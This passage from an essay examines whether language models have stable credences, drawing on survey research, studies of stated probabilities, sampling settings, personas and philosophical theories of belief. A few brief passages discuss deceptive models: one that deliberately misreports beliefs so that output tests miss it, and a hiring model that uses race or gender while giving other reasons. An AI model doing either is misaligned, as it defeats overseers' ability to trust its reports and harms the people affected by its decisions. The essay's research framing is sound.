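Smolin and Wilder's models decide what to do about a patient, a player or an experiment, whereas the models in the other study decide whether to withhold an answer, which their training may have discouraged. Smolin and Wilder also set no threshold above 33.3%, so their results don't show whether models act on too little certainty when a false alarm is worse than a miss.

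Models' decisions about their own abilities are sometimes consistent with their confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions about taking on contracts were approximately rational given their stated chances of success. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran had four models without reasoning answer a question, state their confidence and then decide whether to give the answer to a user. Their confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right.

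Some of the disagreement between studies comes from whether the models reasoned before answering. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six small models decisions with stated costs, much like Smolin and Wilder's. When the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. With reasoning, this fell to 5–8% for three of the models. Smolin and Wilder always asked for reasoning, so their results may not hold for answers given without it.

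Stating the costs and payoffs changed the models' stated probabilities by about 10 to 27 percentage points beyond sampling noise, although the evidence about the event was the same. Reasoning did not solve this problem. In Smolin and Wilder's equation, such a uniform shift would appear as a change in the threshold t, not as a change in belief. Training the models to keep their original probability and choose accordingly reduced the shift to 2 to 12 points when they answered without reasoning, even in domains not in the training data.

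### Information missing from the stated probability

A model's stated probability may also leave out information the model has about a case. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of an illness but diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If those 40 are ill more often than the other 60, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability doesn't. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in four medical tasks, using DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. They found it in all 16 combinations of model and task.

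Adding the model's decision to its stated probability usually improved predictions of the true diagnosis only slightly. The error fell by an average of 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The models' choices also tended to follow their stated probabilities. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices shifted steadily in one direction as the probability rose, and only one combination clearly broke the pattern.

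Measurement error alone would account for some of this missing information. If the stated probability and the decision are both noisy readings of one belief, together they reveal more about it than the stated probability does alone. Smolin and Wilder found that once they had inferred the belief from all 16 answers, the decisions of highly capable models contained little further information about the truth. This check is lenient because the decision being tested was one of the 16 answers used to infer the belief. Even so, the two studies conflict much less than their titles suggest.

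The results on following instructions conflict more clearly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred from each model's medical decisions how heavily it weighted a missed illness against a false alarm. All of the models, including GPT-5, had trouble adopting the weighting that a prompt specified, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra came close to following Smolin and Wilder's thresholds. The newer model may be better at this, but the medical task was also harder, since it included the option of deferring the diagnosis, which carried its own penalty.

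### The limits of the test

Smolin and Wilder test only single decisions about whether one thing is true, not whether a model's beliefs about related events are consistent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests this with 14 linked questions about a stock on a given day and finds incoherent forecasts across 15 models. The incoherence is usually small. For gpt-oss-120b, a trader could exploit the contradictions for an average profit of about 21 cents per $100 staked, and for at least $1 per $100 on 6 of 100 occasions.

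The 16 prompts also cover only some kinds of context effect. They vary the response format and the stakes, but each kind of question has only one wording, and the description of the case never changes. A model could do well on this test and still give a different probability when someone paraphrases the question, as Matta and colleagues found with factual questions. The results may not apply to models that researchers have altered for experiments. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, while models with narrow additional training often did.

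Smolin and Wilder didn't give people the same test, so we have no human benchmark for a concordance of 0.9 and can't tell whether people would be more or less predictable. Researchers could find out by asking doctors to judge the same patient profiles under all 16 prompts, spread over several weeks so that the doctors wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

Even excellent prediction may not show that a model has beliefs. In the blog post *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder points out that a system can be perfectly predictable without having any, so he wants predictions to rest on how a rational agent would act. But a simple medical formula that calculated each patient's risk and compared it with the threshold in the prompt would meet that requirement perfectly, and few people would say that the formula believes the patient is ill. Philosophers disagree about whether successful prediction of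 this kind is enough for belief.

The gap matters most for research on lying. Yamin and colleagues (February 2026) warn that tests based only on outputs would not detect deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model. Estimates of the latent belief have the same limitation, since a model that consistently acted as if a patient were healthy would appear to believe it. Evidence from inside the model could help distinguish what it believes from what it reports. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that altering internal activity associated with truth reliably changes what a model does, although these internal signals were only moderately coherent.

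## How do language models differ from human respondents?

Survey methods assume that a respondent is one person who remembers earlier interviews, answers each question once or twice, and expresses their own views. Any of these assumptions may fail for a language model. Some of the differences make models easier to study than people, while others make it harder to interpret results that resemble human ones.

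### Memory between interviews

When Converse's interviewers returned in 1958, their respondents had held their opinions for two years and might remember some of their earlier answers. A language model without stored memory starts each new conversation with only its weights, which earlier conversations haven't changed.

A language model with no memory of earlier conversations can't repeat a remembered answer, which removes one source of error found in repeated surveys of people. A person who remembers an answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes opinions look steadier than they are. Suppose attitudes don't change and a question has a reliability of 0.48, so that answers in two interviews should correlate at 0.48. If 30% of people simply repeat their earlier answer, the correlation rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.48, or 0.64.

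Stability over time is evidence of a settled opinion in a person but not in a model. People's attitudes that correlate at 0.84 over four years have lasted through four years of news, argument and forgetting. A model can give the same answer in March and in September because its weights have not changed. For a model, the comparable evidence is stability across different prompts.

Models have a memory within a conversation. For each token, a model stores numbers that it uses when processing later tokens, through a mechanism called attention. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate that 64,000 attention links, each carrying 128 numbers, connect the 101st token in Llama 3 70B to the 100 before it. The stored numbers can hold information that the text doesn't show. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the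 line began, and the line ended with that word.

An earlier answer can affect a later one in a language model, as in a person filling out a questionnaire. But apart from tiny rounding differences, the numbers a model stores as it processes a conversation depend only on its weights and the text so far. A researcher can therefore copy a conversation at any point, ask one copy about taxes and then government services, and ask the other about government services without the tax question first. The same comparison in people requires two groups, which also differ in other ways, so order effects are easier to isolate in models.

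Agents that work on long tasks are closer to people in this respect, because they keep earlier answers in their context or save notes to read later. As with survey respondents, this makes it hard to tell a settled opinion from a remembered answer. An agent whose notes record a 70% chance that a bill will pass is likely to say something near 70% again, perhaps only because it has read the note. A researcher could test this by changing the note to 40% and seeing whether the agent's answer moves toward 40%.

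### Repetition and temperature

Few people will answer the same question more than two or three times, and they may notice the repetition. A model can answer it in 1,000 fresh conversations. If its stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of 1,000 replies will typically be within about 0.3 points of the model's long-run average for that prompt. With only two independent answers and the same spread, that margin would be about 7 points. Researchers can therefore detect wording effects in a single model that would be too small to detect in a single person.

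The spread itself is harder to interpret, because the user controls part of it. A language model gives every possible next token a score, x, and a formula with a temperature setting, T, turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(x/T) / sum of e^(x/T) over all tokens

With only two possible answers, changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds to the power 1/T. If a model says "yes" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, the odds are 4 to 1, and other temperatures give these results:

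| Temperature | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |

Other settings have similar effects. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. In this example, with p at 0.75, that set would contain only "yes", so the model would never output "no".

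Keeling and Street argue that if a model has credences, its weights must encode them, so sampling settings chosen by the user cannot be part of those credences. They propose defaulting to the training temperature, usually 1, and to top-p sampling with p = 1, which keeps every token available at its original probability. Smolin and Wilder collected all their answers at a temperature of 1.

Using the default avoids an arbitrary choice, but Keeling and Street still find no positive reason to infer a credence from the spread of answers. They justify the default on the grounds that it gives the probabilities the model learned in training. This justification fits a raw model better than a chat model, because developers further train chat models to give replies that people prefer, which may not preserve those probabilities.

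Temperature can also change the average confidence a model reports. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model answers "90%" in 60% of its replies and "50%" in the rest, and each answer is a single token. Its average is 74%, but this rises to 78% at a temperature of 0.5 and 90% near zero. Two studies that use different temperatures could therefore report different averages for the same model and prompt, even if neither made a mistake.

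People have no setting that controls how random their answers are. Tiredness or haste may make their answers noisier, but an experimenter can't set the noise to zero. Repeating a question many times therefore helps researchers compare models with people mainly on wording effects, which they can measure precisely as long as they hold the model's settings fixed. Repetition helps much less when comparing random noise, because the amount of noise in a model's answers is partly the experimenter's decision.

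### Weights, instance or persona

*The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, gives the example of Reinhold Messner reaching the summit of Everest. Nobody asks whether his body, his mind or his motivation got there, because in people these go together. In a language model, the different things that could count as the individual can be separated. This matters for credences because contradictory credences are incoherent only if the same believer holds them.

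In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects attributing them to the model's weights, partly because the weights don't change during a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different contexts. He also rejects attributing them to the hardware, since successive replies may come from servers in different states and one chip can serve many conversations at once.

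Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reached a similar view in 2025 with a different argument. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Such attributions predict behaviour poorly when applied to the weights and better when applied to the instance, meaning the model in one particular conversation.

Some services switch models mid-conversation. Chalmers counts the whole conversation as one "thread" with one occupant. Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model can't use the old one's stored numbers and has to build its own from the transcript, so a half-finished plan to end a line on "rabbit" may disappear. They also propose two candidates based on personas, which are stable characters with their own values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train. The table shows what each view implies.

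| Candidate believer | Two fresh conversations with one model | One conversation, before and after a change of persona |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same believer | Same believer |
| Instance | Different believers | Same believer |
| Thread | Different believers | Same believer |
| Persona within one instance | Different believers | Different believers |
| Persona within one model | Same believer if the persona is the same | Different believers |

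A language model's persona can change during a long conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who steered Qwen 3 32B towards talking about its own experience. They tracked its internal activity along an "Assistant Axis", which separates assistant-like roles such as librarian from roles such as ghost or demon. The activity drifted away from the assistant end as the model began to describe itself as conscious. The model did not do this when the researchers kept the activity near the assistant end.

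Beckmann and Butlin then shifted the stored traces of the model's own replies in a conversation of this kind by about 15% along the axis, without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. This test is preliminary and covers only one open model, but it suggests that the stored traces carry a persona from one reply to the next.

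It is less clear whether a change of persona also changes a model's factual beliefs. In one study that Beckmann and Butlin cite, an internal signal of whether a claim is true depended on the persona. In another, such signals stayed largely intact when the model played historical figures such as Charles Darwin. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a role like Darwin is a shallow performance by the assistant, while a change of persona changes the model more deeply. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. Detectors that read a model's internal activity may therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from the assistant persona.

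The comparison with human respondents is weakest for prompts that change the model's persona. During a long interview, a person can become bored or irritated, but their values rarely change.

### One person wavering or many people disagreeing

A thousand replies from a language model resemble a poll of 1,000 people if each conversation is a separate believer, but they resemble one person answering 1,000 times if the believer is the model's weights or a persona within the model. The pattern of answers can help distinguish these cases. People differ from one another in lasting ways, so someone who gives an unusual answer to one question tends to give unusual answers to related ones. If one person's answers varied at random, unusual answers would not cluster in this way.

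Fresh conversations with the same prompt start from the same state and differ only once the model starts writing. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment showed that a model's answers predict one another better when they follow the same piece of reasoning, so the answers form clusters. A model's replies therefore resemble one person's at first, then look more like several people's as each conversation develops its own line of thought.

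Another test is to have a model play many different people. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic, ranked them by how convincing they were, and gave their views again. Six models then played each participant, using a profile of that person's demographics, personality and initial views.

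The participants often disagreed about which comment was most convincing, but each model tended to favour the same comments whichever of the 391 people it was imitating. Its rankings were also almost unrelated to those people's own rankings, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02.

Split-ballot experiments give each wording to a different group of people, so Rugg's 16-point gap between "allow" and "forbid" doesn't show how many Americans would have changed their own answers. If the believer in a language model is the weights or the persona, both wordings go to copies of the same respondent, and the gap between the average answers shows how much the wording shifted that respondent's answers. If each instance is a separate believer, the gap again compares two groups.

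### Learning from the experiments themselves

People who take part in a psychology experiment have usually not read about it. A language model's training text probably includes many descriptions of the famous experiments, along with explanations of the right answers. It also includes ordinary writing, which is full of human errors of judgment. A model may therefore make a human mistake because its training text contains that mistake, or avoid it because the text explains it. In either case, the answer does not show how the model handles an unfamiliar problem.

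*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (October 2026) reports that Jev, a decision model, was right in all 500 runs of the classic conjunction task and wrong in all 500 runs of an edited version. Its average confidence on the edited version was about 95%, no lower than on the classic task.

Five hundred runs of one prompt reveal little about how a model responds to others, so the researchers wrote 30 more conjunction tasks. Jev was wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always right on eleven tasks and always wrong on nine. On two, its accuracy was either 0% or 100%, depending on which answer came first.

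Familiarity is the obvious explanation for the difference between the standard and edited tasks, though the study doesn't claim to have shown memorisation. A simple version of that explanation doesn't fit some of the results. Jev got eleven unfamiliar conjunction tasks right every time and made no mistakes in 1,500 runs of three adapted trick questions. Whatever it has learned about conjunctions carries over to some new wordings but not others.

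The same study found a similar problem with framing. Loss wording raised Jev's probability for the gamble by 34 points in the classic task but lowered it by 11 points in an edited version. The study used only one edited version, so the reversal may be due to some detail of the new story. Still, a human-like effect that appears in the classic version and reverses in another is poor evidence that a model weighs losses as people do.

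Similar errors are therefore weaker evidence of similar mechanisms, given where models' answers come from. People also learn ways of talking about probability from one another, but participants who had never heard of Linda still committed the conjunction fallacy. For models, the most informative tests use many new problems with the same structure.

### Going along with the prompt

A prompt can include premises that a model takes for granted. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of rain, a 90% chance that a match will be cancelled if it rains, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Its overall probability of cancellation should be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. If a prompt mentions in passing that it will rain, the model may answer 90%. The two answers are consistent because only the second assumes rain. People also accept premises from context, as when they assume that a survey's scale reflects what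 is normal. But a prompt can even specify a model's identity, as when researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen.

A language model told to act as a particular person does not necessarily change its mind as that person would. When Pohl and colleagues gave six models each participant's real initial view, five predicted final views with no significant bias in either direction. This is a lenient test, since errors in opposite directions cancel. The models' predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models changed position more often than people did, but usually by less. When they had to guess the initial views from the rest of the profile, all six failed and produced too few strong opinions.

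The models also showed context effects of their own. For each topic, half of the participants saw a statement in favour and half saw a statement against. People's support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points after the comments with one version of the statement and by 0.36 with the other. When Gemini 3 Flash played the same people, support fell by 0.54 points if the statement favoured a basic income and by only 0.05 if it opposed one. How much a model's answers shift when it plays a person is therefore not a reliable guide to how much that person's answers would shift.

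A language model's descriptions of itself can change with the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) followed the self-descriptions of two families of small models through their training, using about 90,000 samples of text. Statements denying consciousness were almost absent from the general text on which the models first trained, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that came later. After this later training, the models' answers still depended on how the question was framed, and most of all on the chat template. Without the template, the models largely went back to their earlier behaviour.

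These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones may describe themselves more consistently. Still, the result has no close parallel in surveys, where layout can change people's answers but respondents already know that they are the ones being interviewed.

Šekrst concludes that a model's statement about itself is evidence for what it reports only if the statement refers to the model and depends on the state it reports. Both conditions apply to confidence. The first may fail when a prompt asks a model to answer as a cautious doctor, because "I'm 60% sure" may then describe the doctor. Researchers can test the second much more easily for confidence than for consciousness, because confidence should rise and fall with accuracy and with the model's decisions. In the most capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested, stated probabilities predicted decisions well. Compliance is thus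 a smaller threat to reports of confidence than to reports of consciousness, as long as the researcher knows which character and premises the prompt has supplied.

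## Does human instability excuse instability in models?

If people contradict themselves and still have degrees of belief, it seems unfair to deny degrees of belief to a language model because it contradicts itself. Smolin and Wilder come closest to making this argument in print. They add that people turn fuzzy beliefs into exact numbers imperfectly, and that the way someone asks can influence the result. But they use the comparison to motivate a test of models' consistency, not to excuse models that fail it. The full argument is a reconstruction:

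1. People have credences.
2. People's reports of their credences vary with context.
3. So a system can have credences even if its reports vary with context.
4. Language models' reports vary in relevantly similar ways.
5. So this variation doesn't show that models lack credences.
6. It is unreasonable to demand more consistency from models than people achieve.
7. So the demand that a model have one context-free credence asks too much.

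Line 5 removes an objection to saying that models have credences, but it gives no reason to think they do. A faulty thermometer's readings also vary with its surroundings, and we don't conclude from this that it has beliefs. Line 7 doesn't follow from line 5, because it depends on line 6, a claim about what we may fairly demand. Someone could accept everything up to line 5 and still reject line 6.

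### Do people have credences?

Perhaps people lack credences too. Slovic's work suggests that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. The psychologist Nick Chater goes further in his 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat*, arguing that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires and that the brain improvises them from moment to moment. If he is right, a woman who says that rain is 70% likely probably had no such number in her head before she was asked.

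Keeling and Street distinguish mentalists, who think credences are real mental states that help to cause behaviour, from behaviourists, who use a common definition that derives credences from an agent's choices. The behaviourist method works only if the agent meets certain conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The gamblers in Las Vegas who reversed their preferences didn't meet these conditions, so the method can't assign them credences.

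Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this is a problem with the definitions. They concluded that attempts to reduce degrees of belief to betting behaviour, measure them by it, or analyse them through preferences all fail. They proposed treating "degree of belief" as a basic concept, justified by its role in our best theory of rational belief and decision. On their view, a person who fails a betting test may still have degrees of belief, but we are left without a simple test to apply to a language model.

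Rejecting line 1 doesn't help someone who thinks that people have credences and models don't. It may strengthen the case against requiring a context-free credence, because no known believer would have one. The argument also holds if people have degrees of belief that aren't exact numbers. Keeling and Street suggest that a person's credence disposes her to report figures near it, although any single report may miss it. If that is all we mean by a human credence, we should look for something equally approximate in models.

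### Different kinds of variation

Line 4 is true of some models and some kinds of variation. Describing outcomes as losses shifts many models' choices the same way it shifts people's. But some models also vary in ways that are rarely so extreme in people. Misspellings alone changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers substantially, and GPT-4.1 was fully confident in several conflicting answers to the same question.

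How strongly an instability counts against a model having credences depends on how often systems with and without credences would show it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer is initially 50% sure that a model has credences. If 90% of systems with credences and all systems without them show framing effects, finding one in the model lowers the observer's confidence only to 0.45/0.95, or 47%. If scrambled letters change the answers of 20% of systems with credences and 80% of systems without them, finding that effect instead lowers the observer's confidence from 50% to 0.10/0.50, or 20%.

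Experiments on people help us estimate how much context shifts the answers of systems that have credences, but nobody knows how much it shifts the answers of systems that don't. People may also be a poor guide to other kinds of believer. A language model receives text as tokens, so a scrambled word becomes an unfamiliar sequence of them. If the model's answer changes, it may have misread the question, as a person might mishear one on a bad phone line. In that case, the change wouldn't show whether the model has a stable belief about the original question.

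Models can also be more stable than people. Smolin and Wilder found that framing effects were largely absent in the strongest model they tested, so that model has less instability to excuse.

### Coherence as a norm

Someone who gives two probabilities for one event is incoherent, and we can criticise her for it. The criticism makes sense only if she has credences. It wouldn't apply to a coin that lands heads and then tails, because a coin has none. Incoherence is therefore compatible with having beliefs, as line 5 requires, but it is still a fault, even though other people share it.

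The standard can't be perfect coherence, though. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and a note with the answer is within easy reach. Reading it is reasonable by any ordinary standard. But standard decision theory requires Watson to be certain of every logical truth, including the answer, so under that theory the note is worth nothing to him and he shouldn't make the small effort to read it.

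Ordinary standards do have limits. It would be irrational for Watson to think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". We might therefore try to require coherence only where the logic is obvious, but Elga and Rayo show that this doesn't work for an agent with a single set of credences. Suppose that A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on. If the agent respects every step, then

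credence in A₁ ≤ credence in A₂ ≤ ... ≤ credence in Aₙ

so the agent must also respect the implication from A₁ to Aₙ, even if it takes a long proof to see it. Elga and Rayo's solution is to give one agent several sets of credences, each coherent and each in force under different conditions. They also hold that rationality often requires people to think in ways that bring these sets closer together.

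Watson's excuse doesn't apply to paraphrases, because "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" are obviously equivalent to anyone who sees them together. A better excuse is that the questions don't appear together when a model gets each one in a fresh conversation, or when a person answers them months apart, so neither can compare the answers and reconcile them. But the model's developers can compare the answers and train the model to be more consistent, as Yamin and colleagues did with stated probabilities. Human limits would therefore be a fair standard for models only if models couldn't do better.

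### What the answers are for

Many demands on models come from what we use them for. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. The employer needs to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones, since the model could rely on race or gender and then give other reasons for its choice. This need is just as pressing even though many human interviewers also misjudge their own reasons.

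Scale can justify a stricter standard for models than for people. Suppose a hospital scans patients whose estimated risk is at least 70%, and for some patients one wording of the question produces an estimate of 75% while an equivalent wording produces 60%. If 50 doctors each phrase the question in their own way, some of these patients will get a scan, but none will if one model assesses everyone using the wording that produces 60%.

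But the hospital can solve this problem without a context-free credence. It can use the same prompt every time, compare the model's estimates with what later happened to patients, and correct the estimates accordingly. This would not be enough for a researcher studying lies, who needs to know what the model believes.

Human failings also matter when a model would replace a person. If doctors' estimates shift by 30 points between two wordings and a model's shift by 15, the model may be the better choice even though it is unstable. This comparison is about which does the job better, so it applies whether or not the model has beliefs.

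### One shift, five theories of belief

Whether an unstable answer counts against a belief depends partly on what a belief is. Suppose a woman typically says there is a 75% chance that a new bridge will open before July, but says 60% when asked how likely it is to open by the end of June. Because these are her typical answers, the gap isn't random noise. Suppose also that a language model's answers average 75% and 60% over hundreds of fresh conversations. The philosophers whose theories follow don't discuss this case, so the verdicts are inferences from their views.

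According to representational realism, a belief is an internal state that represents the world and guides what the system does. On this view, the two answers alone don't show what the woman believes. Her brain may hold one estimate, say 68%, which the wording distorts when she answers, or each wording may lead her to form a different estimate. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation.

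Nobody can yet read such an estimate from her brain. In a model, researchers can use a probe, a separate program trained to infer from the model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. If the probe's reading is the same after both questions, the shift looks like an error in reporting. If the reading also changes, either the belief has changed or the probe is responding to the wording. Keeling and Street add that a probe can succeed without detecting beliefs, since it would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to follow the truth.

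Dispositional theories of belief give less weight to internal processes. Schwitzgebel defends a version called superficialism, on which believing something means being disposed to act and react as if it were true, and he applies it to robots and language models. On this view, the woman is disposed to answer 75% to one question and 60% to the other, and there doesn't have to be a hidden fact about which is her real credence. Her other dispositions, such as whether she plans a July commute across the bridge, may fit one figure better. The same is true of the model, although a chatbot that only answers questions has fewer such dispositions to check than an agent that also makes plans.

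Interpretationism, which Goldstein and Lederman defended in 2025, is a closely related view. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that both approaches make the conditions for belief publicly observable. Interpretationists add that the beliefs must make the behaviour look rational. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that this requires only the right patterns in behaviour as a whole, with no particular internal counterpart to each belief.

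A single credence can predict the woman's behaviour fairly well. Suppose she acts on whichever number she has just given, and relies on the bridge being open only if that number is above a threshold. An observer who attributes to her a credence of 67.5% will be wrong after the first question only if the threshold is between 67.5% and 75%, and after the second only if it is between 60% and 67.5%. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the observer is right 92.5% of the time. For an interpretationist, that may well be enough to attribute one credence to her. Attributing two would predict her behaviour better but make her look less rational.

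Interpretationists must also decide who the believer is in the model's case. Goldstein and Lederman attribute beliefs to the instance, and *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) makes a case for minds that belong to characters within a conversation. On either view, the two answers may come from different believers, neither of whom is incoherent. But if the believer is a persona that many conversations share, as on one view that Beckmann and Butlin describe, then a single believer has contradicted itself. Even if there are two believers, it is unreasonable for them to disagree about a bridge because of a paraphrase when they have the same information.

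On a fragmentation view, what someone believes is relative to the task. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. Asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't produce it. If Jack simply believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to specify which information he can access under which conditions, which they record in an "access table".

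Suppose that "by the end of June" makes the woman think of missed deadlines. Her access table might then have these rows:

| Condition | Credence that the bridge opens in time |
|---|---|
| Not thinking about deadlines | 75% |
| Thinking about deadlines | 60% |

The access table explains the woman's answers only if each row covers more than one question. If every paraphrase needs its own row, the table just lists her answers. Elga and Rayo therefore want conditions narrow enough to capture most of a person's rational behaviour, but broad enough to describe it systematically. In this case, other reminders of deadlines should also lower her estimate. The same test works for the model, because an access table doesn't depend on how a mind is built. Elga and Rayo imagine a bar full of aliens with very different minds, two of whom could still have the same information under the same condition.

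Fragmentation is the theory that most readily allows for context-dependent belief, but it doesn't fully excuse the woman, who should reconcile her answers once she notices that the questions are equivalent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the theory promising but a crude simplification. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts it with an account based on how a mind processes its representations. If that account fits language models better, a model's weights could hold one body of information about bridges, which the model processes differently depending on the prompt.

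Defenders of imprecise credences, such as Isaac Levi and James Joyce, represent a person's opinion as a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The woman's credence might be the whole range from 60% to 75%, with the wording determining which figure she reports. Her opinion is then the same both times, and her mistake is to report a more precise figure than her opinion supports.

We can test this by asking her for a range, which should be the same after either question, and by offering her bets. If she follows a cautious rule for betting with imprecise credences, she will buy a $100 ticket on the bridge only for $60 or less and sell one only for $75 or more. If she buys at $75 after one question and sells at $60 after the other, she is certain to lose $15. An imprecise credence can excuse her two answers, but it doesn't excuse acting on each answer as if it were exact. The same test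 would show whether the model's credence is a range or whether the wording also changes its decisions.

### Would people meet the standards for models?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a language model is like a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it should be mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it should roughly obey logic and probability, apply to combinations of statements, and stay the same when a statement is rephrased.
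- **Uniformity:** researchers should be able to read it in the same way across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

These standards apply to the model's internal representation, not to its reports. If the representation stayed at 68% while the model's answers about the bridge moved between 60% and 75%, it could pass the coherence test.

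People would do well on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the accuracy standard with a principle the philosopher Donald Davidson used for interpreting speakers of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming the speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but doesn't need them to be right about monetary policy.

A probe can score well on a test without detecting truth. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had scored over 80% on simple facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected some other property that accompanied truth in the original statements.

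People would only partly meet the standard of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this but think people are coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful. They apply the same reasoning to models, since coherence comes in degrees. But they don't say how much is enough, so it's unclear whether a 15-point shift is too large. They do say that rephrasing shouldn't change the belief researchers extract. In their example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same result as "the dog is to the left of the cup".

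Nobody knows whether people would meet the standard of uniformity, which would require that beliefs about cities and beliefs about numbers could be read from a brain in the same way. For models, Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal pattern marking truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. But we credit people with beliefs without checking their brains for uniformity, so a model's failure to meet the standard would be a poor reason to deny that it has any. Herrmann and Levinstein say the standard is pragmatic, meant to make beliefs easier for researchers to find.

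People's beliefs guide what they do, so they would mostly meet the standard of use. Someone who believes that umbrellas keep people dry takes one when it rains. Researchers can test for use in a model by pushing its internal representation of that belief towards "false". If the model then starts recommending a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence that it was using the representation. Jack's case complicates the standard for both people and models, because he can use what he knows about 23-H to address a letter to Beatrice Ogden but not to greet her by name at her door. A model's representation might likewise guide its answer to one wording of a question but not another, so researchers should test the intervention on several wordings before concluding that the model doesn't use the representation.
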